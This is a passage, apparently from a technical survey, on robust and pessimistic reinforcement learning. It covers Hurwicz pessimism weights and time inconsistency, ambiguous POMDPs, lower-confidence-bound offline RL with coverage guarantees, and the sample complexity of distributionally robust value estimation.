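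The rule gives exact values for a problem in which an adversary takes over the controls with probability $\beta$ at each later step. This problem is a reasonable model of a robot with unreliable motors, which should keep away from a cliff even if its map is perfect, but it does not account for errors in the map.

### Plans that the agent later abandons

Even with rectangular sets, mixing the extremes over several steps can give different values under static and nested evaluation. Suppose an agent receives 10 only after two successes, each with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8, and there is no discounting. The chance of two successes lies between 0.16 and 0.64, so static evaluation, which mixes once over the whole plan, gives $\tfrac12(1.6 + 6.4) = 4.0$ with $\alpha = 1/2$. Nested evaluation, which mixes at each step, gives the second attempt a value of $\tfrac12(4+8) = 6$ and the whole plan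 a value of $\tfrac12(2.4+4.8) = 3.6$.

Now suppose that after a first success, someone will offer the agent 6.3 to stop. The table shows the static values at the start and the value of refusing when the offer arrives.

| $\alpha$ | Plan to refuse | Plan to accept | Value of refusing when offered 6.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.60 | 2.52 | 4 |
| 1/2 | 4.00 | 3.78 | 6 |
| 0 | 6.40 | 5.04 | 8 |

At $\alpha = 1/2$, the agent plans to refuse, because it values refusing at 4.0 and accepting at 3.78. When the offer comes, it accepts, because accepting is now worth 6.3 and refusing 6. Pure maximin accepts and maximax refuses, both in advance and when the offer comes. The agent with $\alpha = 1/2$ reverses its plan for any offer between 6 and about 6.67.

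The static value is higher because it gives half the weight to a model in which both attempts succeed with probability 0.8. The nested value mixes the worst and best cases again at each attempt, which gives a probability of 0.6 both times. For this plan, the difference is $10\,\alpha(1-\alpha)(0.8-0.4)^2$, which is zero only when $\alpha$ is 0 or 1. The relative difference grows with the length of the plan. If the reward required ten successes, the static value would be 0.54 and the nested value 0.06. The difference remains even if the probabilities can vary independently between attempts, because the worst case is still 0.4 every time and the best case 0.8.

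*Recursive Preferences and Ambiguity Attitudes* (Marinacci, Principi and Stanca, 2026) provides a test for such conflicts. It uses two functions, $I_0$, which scores a whole plan from the start, and $I_{+1}$, which scores only the uncertainty that the next step will resolve. The paper shows that if preferences are monotone and *recursive*, which includes never overturning an earlier choice, both functions exist and satisfy a condition called *generalized rectangularity*. This condition requires that, discounting aside, scoring the whole plan with $I_0$ gives the same number as scoring each continuation with $I_0$ and combining those scores with $I_{+1}$.

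The static Hurwicz score fails the test. Bets that depend only on the first attempt force $I_{+1}$ to be the one-step Hurwicz score, which assigns a value of 3.6 to a payment of 6 after a first success. Since the continuation after a first success is worth 6, the condition requires the whole plan to be worth 3.6, but its static score is 4.0. Nested evaluation passes because it builds the score of the whole plan from one-step scores. But the result is no longer a weighted average of the plan's worst and best returns with the stated weights.

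Marinacci and colleagues also prove that monotone recursive preferences that satisfy uncertainty aversion belong to the *variational* family, which includes the worst-case rule and the entropic penalty. Uncertainty aversion is the liking for hedges that Gilboa and Schmeidler assumed. A Hurwicz agent with a low $\alpha$ can dislike hedges. At $\alpha = 0.3$, Risky is worth 6.12, and so is its mirror image with a sure 1.8 added. A coin toss between the two is worth only 5.4 because it removes the uncertainty about $p$ that the agent hoped to gain from.

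**Equilibrium between present and future selves.** Huang and Yu (2021), in *Optimal Stopping under Model Ambiguity*, keep the static score and accept that the agent will recalculate it at each state. The agent chooses when to stop and collect a payoff so as to maximize this score, which is $\alpha$ times the worst expected payoff plus $1-\alpha$ times the best. They cite Schröder (2011) and Beissner, Lin and Riedel (2016) as showing that this objective is inconsistent over time even when the set of models is rectangular.

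Their remedy, which goes back to Robert Strotz in 1955, treats the choices of future selves as a constraint. An *equilibrium* is a stopping rule from which no future self wants to deviate. In the example, the agent knows it will accept 6.3, so it values the plan at 3.78 from the start.

Nested evaluation gives the same answer with that offer, but not in every case. Suppose there is no later offer and the agent can take 3.8 instead of starting. An equilibrium agent starts because it still scores the full plan at 4.0, while a nested agent scores the plan at 3.6 and takes the 3.8.

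Huang and Yu prove that a fixed-point iteration from any initial stopping policy converges to an equilibrium when the state follows a one-dimensional diffusion (a continuous random process) with uncertain drift and volatility. When they apply this to investment decisions, they find that more ambiguity-averse agents stop sooner. Similarly, in the two-success example, agents with $\alpha$ above 0.425 accept the offer of 6.3 when it arrives. But that depends on the offer being certain. If stopping gave a ticket with an expected value somewhere between 3 and 10, only agents with $\alpha$ below 2/3 would accept.

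**Hidden states.** Saghafian (2018), in *Ambiguous partially observable Markov decision processes*, applies nested evaluation to partially observable problems, where the agent cannot see the state. The agent instead keeps a *belief*, a probability distribution over states, which it updates from noisy observations. Saghafian uses a set of models for both the transitions and the observations. For each action, the backup computes the expected value of the updated belief under each model, then mixes the lowest and highest results. He proves that this backup is a contraction.

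Without ambiguity, the finite-horizon value function is convex and piecewise linear in the belief, so ordinary solvers can represent it with a finite list of linear functions. With ambiguity, the worst-case term can break convexity, because a minimum of convex functions, unlike a maximum, need not be convex. Saghafian shows that the value function remains convex and piecewise linear if the worst model does not depend on the belief. One sufficient condition is that, for each action, one model gives less informative observations than all the others.

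Saghafian acknowledges that such preferences can be dynamically inconsistent and suggests either restricting $\alpha$ to certain values or letting the agent adjust it over time. In the two-success example, Bayes' rule gives the right adjustment if we treat $\alpha = 1/2$ as the probability of the bad model, where both chances are 0.4. A first success is twice as likely under the good model, so the weight falls to 1/3. Refusing is then worth $\tfrac13\times4 + \tfrac23\times8 = 6.67$, and the agent keeps to its plan. This update works because the same model is worst for both plans.

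The policies he computes keep $\alpha$ fixed. The agent doesn't later reverse its planned choices, since the recursion already accounts for them, but the policies may not maximize the static score that the agent would assign at the start. His agent also learns about the hidden state but not which model is true, because each backup considers every model again.

### Choosing the pessimism weight

One defence of $\alpha$ is that it describes how people respond to ambiguity. Saghafian cites a survey in which entrepreneurs showed little aversion to ambiguity and experiments in which people who felt competent preferred ambiguous options. These findings support having an adjustable weight in a model of behaviour, but they don't determine which weight a hospital should use for its patients.

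Arrow and Hurwicz's axioms do not determine $\alpha$ either. They imply that only the worst and best outcomes matter, which Denœux (2019), in *Decision-Making with Belief Functions*, regards as a strong argument for the Hurwicz criterion. But they do not even require the two extremes to be combined as a weighted average.

The charge that $\alpha$ is arbitrary has less force when the decision changes at only a few points. Denœux gives an example with four stocks and three economic scenarios, to which the last column adds the weights at which each stock is the Hurwicz choice:

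| Stock | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 | Scenario 3 | Chosen when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37 | 25 | 23 | $\alpha > 0.975$ |
| 2 | 49 | 70 | 2 | never |
| 3 | 4 | 96 | 1 | $\alpha < 0.49$ |
| 4 | 22 | 76 | 25 | $0.49 < \alpha < 0.975$ |

An investor who leans even slightly towards caution, but is not almost completely pessimistic, should buy stock 4 and doesn't need to choose an exact weight. A planner facing a sequential problem can also avoid choosing an exact weight by solving the problem for several weights and noting where the policy changes.

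Saghafian tries to choose $\alpha$ by comparing how well different values perform. His test problem has three states, three observations, three actions and three models, over three periods. For 231 starting beliefs, he measures how much less reward the Hurwicz policy earns than a planner who knows the true model. On average, weights between 0.6 and 0.9 beat both extremes, and 0.7 does best. He reports similar results in other settings.

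That average treats the three models as equally likely. An agent that accepts this scoring has a prior over models and can maximize the average directly by including its beliefs about the models in the state. Saghafian notes this possibility for known model probabilities. The experiment therefore finds the best Hurwicz policy by a Bayesian standard, and a policy that maximizes the average directly would score at least as well. The result may still be useful if the Bayesian problem is too large to solve.

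His bound on the loss is the same for every $\alpha$, so it doesn't help in choosing $\alpha$. It is also very loose. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a long horizon, it is $5{,}670\,\xi g$, where $g$ is the largest one-period reward in absolute value and $\xi$ measures how much the models differ. No policy can lose more than $20g$. With three states and three observations, the bound falls below $20g$ only if the models' joint probabilities of next state and observation differ by less than about 0.0004.

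Saghafian also claims that around any $\alpha$ strictly between 0 and 1 there is a range of weights that give exactly the same policy at every belief. A variant of Safe and Risky is a counterexample. In this variant, the agent believes with probability $q$ that it is in a state where Risky can give a reward, and otherwise Risky gives none. The agent should choose Risky when $q(7.2 - 3.6\alpha) > 5$. The threshold for $q$ is 0.926 at $\alpha = 0.5$ and 0.920 at $\alpha = 0.49$, and any change in $\alpha$ moves it. A small change affects the policy only at beliefs near a threshold, which is still reassuring in practice. With finitely many fully observed states and no ties, a small enough change in $\alpha$ does leave the policy exactly the same.

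A more serious difficulty is that the same $\alpha$ means different things in static and nested evaluation. *Planning with Robust (L)RTDP* (Buffet and Aberdeen, 2004) describes an agent that incurs a cost at every attempt until it reaches a goal. One action costs 1 and succeeds with probability 0.3, so its expected total cost is 3.33. The other costs a little less, but its success probability could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.5. Its expected total cost is 2.90 at the midpoint, 8.90 in the worst case and 1.70 in the best.

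The agent prefers the known action once $\alpha$ exceeds about 0.23 under static evaluation, but only above 0.59 under nested evaluation. Because the interval is symmetric, the nested backup at $\alpha = 1/2$ equals the ordinary backup and gives a cost of 2.90, while the static mixture gives 5.30. The static cost is higher because a single low success probability applies to every attempt. An $\alpha$ estimated from people's choices between whole plans should therefore not be used directly in a backup.

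### Averaging over models and breaking ties

*Soft-robust* methods use a probability distribution over the uncertainty set and optimize an average instead of mixing the extremes. The result again depends on where the averaging takes place. If all success probabilities in Buffet and Aberdeen's interval are equally likely, the uncertain action's average total cost is 3.52, so the known action is better. Averaging the transition probabilities inside the backup would give the midpoint model and a cost of 2.90. This leaves out the effect of a success probability that stays low across repeated attempts. Averaging whole returns includes that effect, but the problem no longer reduces to an ordinary MDP with the original states.

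An average also requires a prior, and if every listed model gets equal probability, the result depends on how the models are listed. Denœux illustrates this with the stocks. Equal weights on the three scenarios favour stock 4. If the investor splits the first scenario in two according to whether there is life on Mars, equal weights on the four scenarios favour stock 2. Hurwicz scores don't change, because duplicating a scenario affects neither the minimum nor the maximum. Someone with evidence about the models' probabilities would divide the first scenario's probability between its two halves and leave the others unchanged, so the objection applies to equal weighting by default, not to averaging in general.

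Yager's *ordered weighted average*, which Denœux also reviews, lies between the two approaches. It sorts the outcomes from best to worst and assigns a weight to each rank, so middle outcomes count as well. Yager picks the most evenly spread weights that give a chosen degree of optimism. A backup could apply the same weights to the next values under a finite list of models, and it would remain monotone and a contraction, since sorting preserves both properties. But duplicating a model in the list can change the result.

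Abate, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes*, keep the full worst-case guarantee and use other models only to choose among policies that tie for the best worst-case value. One policy *dominates* another if it does at least as well under every model and better under at least one. Abate and colleagues prove that, for s-rectangular sets, some policy is both robustly optimal and undominated.

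In one example, the first action reaches a rewarding state with probability $\xi$ and the second with probability $2\xi$, where $\xi$ lies between 0 and 0.5. In the worst case $\xi$ is 0 and every policy earns nothing, so a robust planner ranks both actions equally. Yet always taking the second action dominates every other policy, because it earns more whenever $\xi$ is positive.

A planner can often find an undominated policy by first computing the robust optimal policies and then keeping those with the highest best-case return. If only one policy remains, it is undominated. If several remain, Abate and colleagues compare how fast each policy's value changes as the model moves from the worst case towards the best.

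Tests of the method used grid worlds in which some actions had a known chance of slipping and others had an uncertain chance, which equalled the known one at worst and was lower at best. When actions tied on worst-case value, PRISM, a widely used solver, tended to return whichever came first in the input. On a grid with 10,000 states, it returned the undominated action in 21% of states when the input listed that action second. The extra best-case pass raised this to 100% and increased the running time from 49 to 54 seconds.

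A Hurwicz backup with $\alpha$ slightly below 1 also breaks ties in favour of higher best-case values. In a finite problem with sa-rectangular sets, its policy remains robustly optimal if $\alpha$ is close enough to 1, but the threshold depends on the problem. The two-stage procedure does not require finding this threshold.

It also gives up the main benefit of mixing. In Pittarelli's example, only the action with the slightly better worst case is robustly optimal, so the procedure has no tie to break and rejects the action that could be worth hundreds more. Abate and colleagues propose extending the method to policies whose worst case is within some $\varepsilon$ of the best. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the planner could consider the rejected action, but the user would then have to justify $\varepsilon$ instead of $\alpha$.

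## Guarantees when the model is estimated from data

The backups so far assume that the nominal model and the uncertainty set are given. In practice, an agent estimates the model from data, and the right response to the estimation error depends on the agent's goal. The goal may be to perform well in the environment that produced the data, even though the data are limited. It may instead be to perform well in every environment within a chosen distance of that one, for example because the agent learns in a simulator and will later act in the real world.

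In the Safe and Risky problem, 15 successes in 25 trials leave the success probability $p$ between about 0.4 and 0.8. If the trials come from the environment in which the agent will act, 2,500 trials with the same success rate narrow this range to between 0.58 and 0.62. Even at the low end, Risky is then worth 5.2, more than Safe's 5. If the trials instead come from a simulator whose $p$ may be off by 0.2, more trials pin down the simulator's $p$, but the real $p$ can still be anywhere between about 0.4 and 0.8. A worst-case agent therefore chooses Safe however long it runs the simulator. An uncertainty set that covers a mismatch between environments should keep a fixed size, rather than shrink as data accumulate like a margin for sampling error.

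### A rarely tried action that looks best

In *offline* reinforcement learning, the agent has a fixed dataset and can't run further trials. Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, show how learning from such a dataset can fail in a problem with a single decision. One action always gives a reward of 1/2. Another gives 1 with probability 1/4 and otherwise 0. Suppose the dataset contains 99 observations of the first action and one of the second. With probability 1/4, that one observation is a 1, and an agent that picks the action with the highest average reward chooses the second. Its expected reward is then 1/4 lower per play. More observations of the first action don't make this mistake less likely. With ten such inferior actions, each observed once, the probability that at least one has a higher average than the first action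 is 94%.

The remedy is to rank actions by a *lower confidence bound*, the estimate minus a margin that depends on how often the data contain the action. For rewards between 0 and 1, Rashidinejad and colleagues use

$$b(a) = \sqrt{\frac{\log(2A/\delta)}{2\,n(a)}},$$

where $A$ is the number of actions, $n(a)$ the number of observations of action $a$, and $\delta$ the accepted probability that some estimate is off by more than its margin. In the example with two actions and $\delta = 0.05$, the margin is 0.15 for the first action and 1.48 for the second. Their scores are 0.35 and −0.48, so the agent chooses correctly.

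A short argument shows what the margin achieves. Let $\hat r(a)$ be the average observed reward, $r(a)$ the true mean, and $\hat a$ the action with the highest lower bound. If every estimate is within its margin, then for any action $a$

$$r(\hat a) \;\ge\; \hat r(\hat a) - b(\hat a) \;\ge\; \hat r(a) - b(a) \;\ge\; r(a) - 2b(a).$$

The agent therefore loses at most $2b(a)$ relative to $a$, regardless of the margin $b(\hat a)$ of the action $\hat a$ it chose. If the agent did not subtract the margins, the same reasoning would give a loss of up to $b(a) + b(\hat a)$, which can be large because the agent would tend to choose actions with unreliable estimates.

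### Pessimistic value iteration

Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, apply the idea to problems with $H$ steps, rewards between 0 and 1 and no discounting. Their algorithm starts with $\hat V_{H+1} = 0$ and works backwards through

$$\hat Q_h(s,a) = \hat r_h(s,a) + \hat P_h(s,a)\cdot \hat V_{h+1} - \Gamma_h(s,a), \qquad \hat V_h(s) = \max_a \hat Q_h(s,a),$$

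where $\hat r_h$ and $\hat P_h$ are estimates from the data. The algorithm also clips each score to lie between 0 and the number of steps left. The margin $\Gamma_h$ must be large enough that, with high probability, it covers the error in the estimated backup of $\hat V_{h+1}$ at every state, action and step. In a small tabular problem a multiple of $H/\sqrt{n}$ will do, where $n$ is the number of observations of that state and action.

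The survey *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this pessimism as the usual exploration method with its sign reversed. An agent that can run new trials adds a bonus to actions it knows little about, because trying them yields information. An offline agent would suffer the consequences of a mistake without learning from it, so it subtracts a margin instead. The survey also describes a version of Q-learning that subtracts the margin directly from the action values, without building a transition model.

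Backward induction from the last step shows that $\hat V_h$ is a lower bound on the resulting policy's true value. Subtracting the margin keeps $\hat Q_h$ no higher than the true backup of $\hat V_{h+1}$. If $\hat V_{h+1}$ is a lower bound on the policy's true value from step $h+1$, then that backup is no higher than the policy's true value from step $h$, because the true backup is monotone. As in Petrik and Russell's construction, the margin has to cover only the error in the average next value.

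The loss follows from a similar recursion. Take any comparison policy $\pi$. The score $\hat Q_h$ is at most $2\Gamma_h$ below the true backup of $\hat V_{h+1}$: once for the estimation error and once for the subtraction. The gap between the value of $\pi$ and $\hat V_h$ is therefore at most $2\Gamma_h$ at the action that $\pi$ takes, plus the expected gap at the next step. Adding these up gives

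$$V^{\pi}_1(s) - V^{\hat\pi}_1(s) \;\le\; 2\sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathbb E_\pi\big[\Gamma_h(s_h,a_h)\,\big|\,s_1 = s\big],$$

where $\hat\pi$ is the policy the algorithm returns. Only the margins along the path of $\pi$ count. A state that $\pi$ never visits can have a wildly wrong estimate without making the bound any worse.

Jin and colleagues do not assume that the data are plentiful everywhere. The data collector may even have chosen actions adaptively, as long as rewards and next states came from the true environment. But if the data miss the path of a good policy, the inequality is not very informative about that policy, because the margins along that path are as large as the values themselves.

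**Linear models.** When there are too many states to count visits, Jin and colleagues assume that rewards and transition probabilities are linear in a known list of features $\phi(s,a)$. The margin becomes

$$\Gamma_h(s,a) = \beta\sqrt{\phi(s,a)^\top\Lambda_h^{-1}\phi(s,a)},$$

where $\Lambda_h$ is the identity matrix plus the sum of $\phi\phi^\top$ over the observed pairs. If every pair has its own feature, this is $\beta/\sqrt{n+1}$, a count-based margin again. With shared features, an action that nobody has tried in a given state can still have a small margin if its features resemble those of well-observed pairs. The linearity assumption is what justifies that confidence, and if it is false the margin may be far too small. Neural networks offer no comparable formula, which is why their users often measure uncertainty by the disagreement within an ensemble of networks.

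### Coverage

Rashidinejad and colleagues turn the sum of margins into a rate by measuring *coverage*, which is how well the data include what the comparison policy $\pi$ does. Let $d^\pi(s,a)$ be the share of discounted time that $\pi$ spends in state $s$ taking action $a$, and let $\mu(s,a)$ be the probability of that pair in the data. The coverage coefficient $C^\pi$ is the largest value of $d^\pi(s,a)/\mu(s,a)$ over all pairs. It equals 1 if the data come from $\pi$ itself. For a single decision, it is 20 if $\pi$'s action makes up 5% of the data. It is infinite if the data omit a state-action pair that $\pi$ visits. Much of the earlier theory required a small coefficient for every policy, but this analysis requires one only for a single good policy.

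For discounted problems with $S$ states and $N$ observations, they prove that pessimistic value iteration loses at most about

$$\sqrt{\frac{S\,C^*}{(1-\gamma)^5 N}}$$

relative to the optimal policy, whose coefficient is $C^*$, ignoring constants and logarithms. When the data come almost entirely from the optimal policy, the loss shrinks as $1/N$ instead of $1/\sqrt N$. They also show that no method can guarantee much less than $\sqrt{S(C^*-1)/((1-\gamma)^3N)}$. For $C^*$ well above 1, the two results differ in the number of samples by a factor of $1/(1-\gamma)^2$, which is 100 at $\gamma = 0.9$.

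These theorems describe rates, and their constants are too large for practical use. The proof sets the margin to $\sqrt{L/n}/(1-\gamma)$, where $L$ is 2,000 times a logarithm. It also splits the data into a separate batch for each round so that the estimated transitions are independent of the values they multiply. In a problem with 100 states, two actions, $\gamma = 0.9$ and 100 million observations spread evenly, the margin is about 47, although no value can exceed 10. Every update therefore gives a negative value. Since the algorithm accepts only increases, it keeps its starting policy, which copies the most common action in each state.

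Copying the most common action in the data can beat pessimism. Suppose there is one state and the best action makes up 80% of the data, so that $C^* = 1.25$. With 100 observations, the chance that some other action is more common is at most about 2 in 10 billion. Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that no size of margin lets the lower-confidence-bound rule both match this kind of exponential rate and achieve the best possible rate when $C^*$ is large.

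With several states, the comparison reverses, and the lower-confidence-bound rule does better than copying. At the same $C^* = 1.25$, the 20% of observations that show other actions can be concentrated in a quarter of the states, where they outnumber the best action. Copying then fails in those states however much data there is, while the lower-confidence-bound rule still learns the right actions. When actions do not affect later states, the rule also has the best possible rate for every $C^*$. Rashidinejad and colleagues conjecture that the same is true of sequential problems.

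**Variance-based margins.** A margin proportional to $H/\sqrt n$ allows for next values anywhere from 0 to $H$. The survey *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025) describes a tighter margin, proportional to the standard deviation of the reward plus next value, divided by $\sqrt n$. If an action leads to states of similar value, uncertainty about which one comes next hardly matters, and this margin is close to zero even when $n$ is small. Rashidinejad and colleagues expect that combining such margins with variance reduction would remove the factor of 100 in the example above.

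### Optimistic rules can have the same worst case

These results seem to settle that an offline agent should be pessimistic. Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, dispute this. They study single decisions among $k$ actions with fixed numbers of observations $n_i$, and rules that choose the action with the highest

$$\hat\mu_i + \frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{n_i}},$$

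where $\hat\mu_i$ is the average observed reward. A negative $\alpha$ gives a pessimistic rule, zero a neutral one, and a positive $\alpha$ an optimistic one. (This $\alpha$ is not the pessimism weight of a Hurwicz backup.) They prove that, for every $\alpha$ up to the size of an ordinary confidence margin in either direction, the worst-case expected loss is of order $1/\sqrt{\min_i n_i}$, up to a logarithmic factor. No rule can do better than this order, so all of them are nearly *minimax optimal*, meaning that their worst-case loss is close to the smallest possible.

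The earlier example shows why. Keep the action that always pays 1/2, observed 99 times, and the risky action observed once, but let the risky action's true mean be either 0.25 or 0.9. With the margins computed above, the pessimistic rule always takes the well-tried action and the optimistic rule always takes the other, whatever the single observation was. The neutral rule follows the observation. Their expected losses are:

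| True mean of the rarely tried action | Pessimistic | Neutral | Optimistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0 | 0.06 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0 |

Pessimism has the highest worst-case loss here. This does not contradict the theorems in its favour, because they assume a bound on the coverage coefficient. In the second row, the best action makes up only 1% of the data, so $C^*$ is 100 and the guarantee is nearly vacuous. Xiao and colleagues allow the best action to be the one with the fewest observations, which makes the worst case equally bad for every method. The argument for pessimism therefore depends on the assumption that the data cover a good policy.

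Without that assumption, even the finer criterion used by Xiao and colleagues does not pick a winner. It compares each rule's performance on each problem with the best that any nearly minimax rule achieves there. They prove that every rule is worse than this benchmark by an arbitrarily large factor on some problem. The proof uses two actions and a pair of mirror-image problems. A rule that favours the first action makes far fewer mistakes in one problem and far more in the other, so no rule can match the best in both.

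This result is less damaging than it sounds. In the paper's construction, with 100 observations of each action, the rule that does not lean errs with probability about 8 in 10 trillion. A rule that leans the right way can reduce this to about 1 in 100 quadrillion. That is around 70,000 times smaller, but both probabilities are so small that no user would notice the difference.

The pessimistic rule does well if the data contain many observations of at least one good action, while the optimistic rule does well if they contain many observations of every bad action, because any remaining action must then be good. Xiao and colleagues suppose that a random subset of $m$ out of $k$ actions has many observations and the others have one each. The probability that the pessimistic rule has the better loss bound is then at least $1 - m!(k-m)!/k!$. This lower bound is only 50% when $k=2$ and $m=1$, but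 99.6% when $k=10$ and $m=5$. Their simulations, which measure losses instead of bounds, show the same pattern. Records of decisions by competent doctors or drivers favour pessimism even more, because such people tend to repeat good actions.

Xiao and colleagues also give a criterion that pessimism satisfies. They divide a rule's loss on each problem by the error that would remain in estimating the best action's value even if that action were known. By this measure, the pessimistic rule is within a factor of about $\sqrt{\log n}$ of the best possible, where $n$ is the total number of observations, while the neutral and optimistic rules can be worse by an unbounded factor. Dividing by this error reduces the weight of large losses on problems where the best action is rarely observed, which is exactly where pessimism does badly. Xiao and colleagues therefore offer the criterion as a characterization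 of when pessimism helps, and it gives no independent reason to care less about those problems.

### How many samples a robust value needs

Learning a policy that is safe in nearby environments is a different statistical problem, because the agent samples from the nominal environment but must do well under the worst model within a fixed distance of it. In *The Curious Price of Distributional Robustness in Reinforcement Learning*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2023) ask whether this takes more data than ordinary learning. They assume a simulator that can generate next states for any state and action, known rewards between 0 and 1, and uncertainty sets that are rectangular by state and action. The agent estimates the transition probabilities from the same number of samples for each state-action pair, then runs robust value iteration.

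The results cover two distances. *Total variation* is half the $L_1$ distance, so a radius of 0.2 corresponds to the $L_1$ budget of 0.4 used earlier. The *chi-squared divergence* of $p$ from the nominal $\hat p$ is $\sum_{s'}\hat p(s')\,(1 - p(s')/\hat p(s'))^2$. The table gives the total number of samples needed to come within $\varepsilon$ of the optimal value, ignoring constants and logarithms. The last column gives the factor multiplying $SA/\varepsilon^2$ when $\gamma = 0.99$.

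| Target | Samples | At $\gamma = 0.99$ |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary value | $\dfrac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^3\varepsilon^2}$ | 1,000,000 |
| Robust value, total variation, radius $\sigma = 0.2$ | $\dfrac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^2\max\{1-\gamma,\sigma\}\,\varepsilon^2}$ | 50,000 |
| Robust value, chi-squared, radius about 1 | $\dfrac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^4\varepsilon^2}$ | 100,000,000 |

Shi and colleagues prove lower bounds that match all three rows, using earlier work for the first row. For other chi-squared radii, their upper and lower bounds can differ by a power of $1/(1-\gamma)$.

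**Why total variation needs fewer samples.** The adversary can always move probability $\sigma$ to the state with the lowest value. Let $M$ and $m$ be the highest and lowest robust values. The best state then satisfies $M \le 1 + \gamma[(1-\sigma)M + \sigma m]$, and since $m$ is not negative, rearranging gives

$$M - m \;\le\; \frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-\sigma)}.$$

At $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\sigma = 0.2$, robust values can differ by at most 4.8, whereas ordinary values can differ by up to 100. When next states differ less in value, errors in their estimated probabilities have less effect on the backup, so the agent needs fewer samples.

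The reduction comes from the objective, not from the agent learning more. A planner that assumes a 20% chance of disaster at every step gives little weight to differences between outcomes far in the future, just as contamination sets made the agent more short-sighted. The $\varepsilon$ in the second row is also a loss in robust value, so a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the robust optimum may be much further from optimal in the nominal environment.

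**Why chi-squared sets can need more.** A chi-squared adversary can only reweight events that the nominal model allows, but it can magnify rare ones. If a bad next state has nominal probability $q$, the adversary can raise this to

$$q + \sqrt{\sigma q(1-q)}.$$

If $\sigma = 1$ and the true $q$ is 0.001, the worst-case probability is 0.033. An agent that draws 1,000 samples has a 37% chance of never seeing the bad state, in which case it estimates a worst-case probability of zero. If it sees the state twice, its estimate is 0.047. An ordinary planner's estimate would be off by only 0.001 in either case, and so would a total-variation planner's, because its adversary adds the same $\sigma$ to any estimate.

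When the adversary does not run out of probability to remove, the chi-squared backup has a simple form. The worst next value is

$$\hat p\cdot V - \sqrt{\sigma\,\mathrm{Var}_{\hat p}(V)}.$$

When the radius is proportional to $1/n$, this is the variance-based margin for sampling error. So the same backup serves either purpose, depending on whether the radius shrinks as more data are collected.

An agent may also face both problems, learning from a fixed dataset collected in one environment and acting in another. It can then subtract a margin for sampling error from the robust backup, and by the earlier induction the result is a lower bound on the policy's robust value. The loss is again at most twice the sum of the margins along the comparison policy's path, but the path is now the one that policy follows under the worst-case model for the computed values. The data must therefore cover states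 to which the adversary would drive a good policy, even if that policy rarely visits them in the nominal environment. Shi and colleagues avoid this in their offline result by assuming that every state-action pair has probability at least $\mu_{\min}$ in the data. The factor $SA$ in their bounds then becomes $1/\mu_{\min}$.

### Robust Q-learning from samples

Q-learning can learn from single transitions because the value of one sampled next state equals the expected next value on average. A robust version needs a target whose average equals the worst-case value.

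Averaging Wang and Zou's target for contamination sets over next states gives exactly the robust backup, because the worst-case formula is linear in the nominal probabilities.

The same trick fails for total variation. Shi and colleagues write the worst next value as

$$\min_p p\cdot V = \max_{c}\Big[\hat p\cdot \min(V,c) - \sigma\big(c - \min_x V(x)\big)\Big],$$

where the cap $c$ ranges between the lowest and highest values. If the agent replaces $\hat p$ with sampled frequencies, the maximum runs over noisy averages and is too high on average, another case of maximization bias.

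In the earlier three-state example, where the nominal next value is 6.5, a radius of 0.2 gives a robust value of 4.5. With a single sample, the adversary moves 0.2 of probability from the observed state to the worst one, and the average result is $0.8 \times 6.5 = 5.2$. That is the value for the contamination set, so the agent would be solving the wrong problem with nothing to indicate the error. The average falls to 4.79 with two samples per update and to 4.53 with five. For a chi-squared set, a single sample gives an average of 6.5, the nominal value, and so no protection, because the adversary cannot move probability to a state that the sample does not contain.

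**Finite lists of models.** Suppose instead that each state and action has a short list of possible next-state distributions, and the agent has a simulator for each. Drawing one next state from each simulator and using the lowest value is too pessimistic. If Risky succeeds with probability 0.4 under one model and 0.8 under the other, the lower of two independent draws is 10 only if both succeed, so it averages 3.2, while the correct worst-case expected value is 4.

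The agent should average before it minimizes. It keeps a table $Q_j(s,a)$ for each model $j$ and, after drawing $s'$ from that model, updates

$$Q_j(s,a) \leftarrow Q_j(s,a) + \eta\Big[r(s,a) + \gamma\max_{a'}\min_i Q_i(s',a') - Q_j(s,a)\Big].$$

Each table learns the expected target under its own model, and the method takes the minimum of these expectations. Taking a minimum or a maximum never widens the gap between two sets of tables, so the expected update contracts at rate $\gamma$ and the usual convergence argument applies, as long as the agent keeps sampling every model at every state and action. The method needs one table and one stream of samples per model, and it treats the list of models as rectangular.

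### Long-run average reward

Discounting suits tasks that end or become less important over time. For a factory or communications network that runs indefinitely, the natural objective is the long-run average reward per step. The worst-case version of this objective is harder to learn because no discount factor makes the backup a contraction. Adding 1 to every value adds 1 to every backed-up value, so two value functions that differ by a constant never get closer.

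Xu, Ganesh and Aggarwal (2025), in *Efficient Q-Learning and Actor-Critic Methods for Robust Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, solve this by measuring distance in a way that ignores any constant added to all values. This can work for contamination sets because the term for the lowest value shifts all values equally. Only the remaining term affects differences between states, and it shrinks them by a factor of $1-R$ in each round. Xu and colleagues construct a suitable distance for total-variation sets and for Wasserstein sets, which limit how far the adversary can move probability between states, given some measure of distance between those states.

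Robust average-reward Q-learning provably comes within $\varepsilon$ of the correct action values after a number of samples proportional to $1/\varepsilon^2$, ignoring logarithmic factors. Earlier results showed only that it eventually converges. An *actor-critic* method, which alternates between estimating a policy's worst-case values and improving the policy, needs about $SA/\varepsilon^2$ samples for contamination sets and $(SA)^2/\varepsilon^2$ for the other two kinds of set, because their nonlinear worst case takes more samples to estimate.

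The results assume ergodicity, which means roughly that the agent keeps returning to the same states and the effect of its starting point fades. The nominal environment must be ergodic, and the radius must be small enough that every model in the set is ergodic too. The results also require a condition on how much the state sequences of different policies overlap. A robot that can break permanently would violate ergodicity, although irreversible damage is a common reason to want a robust policy.

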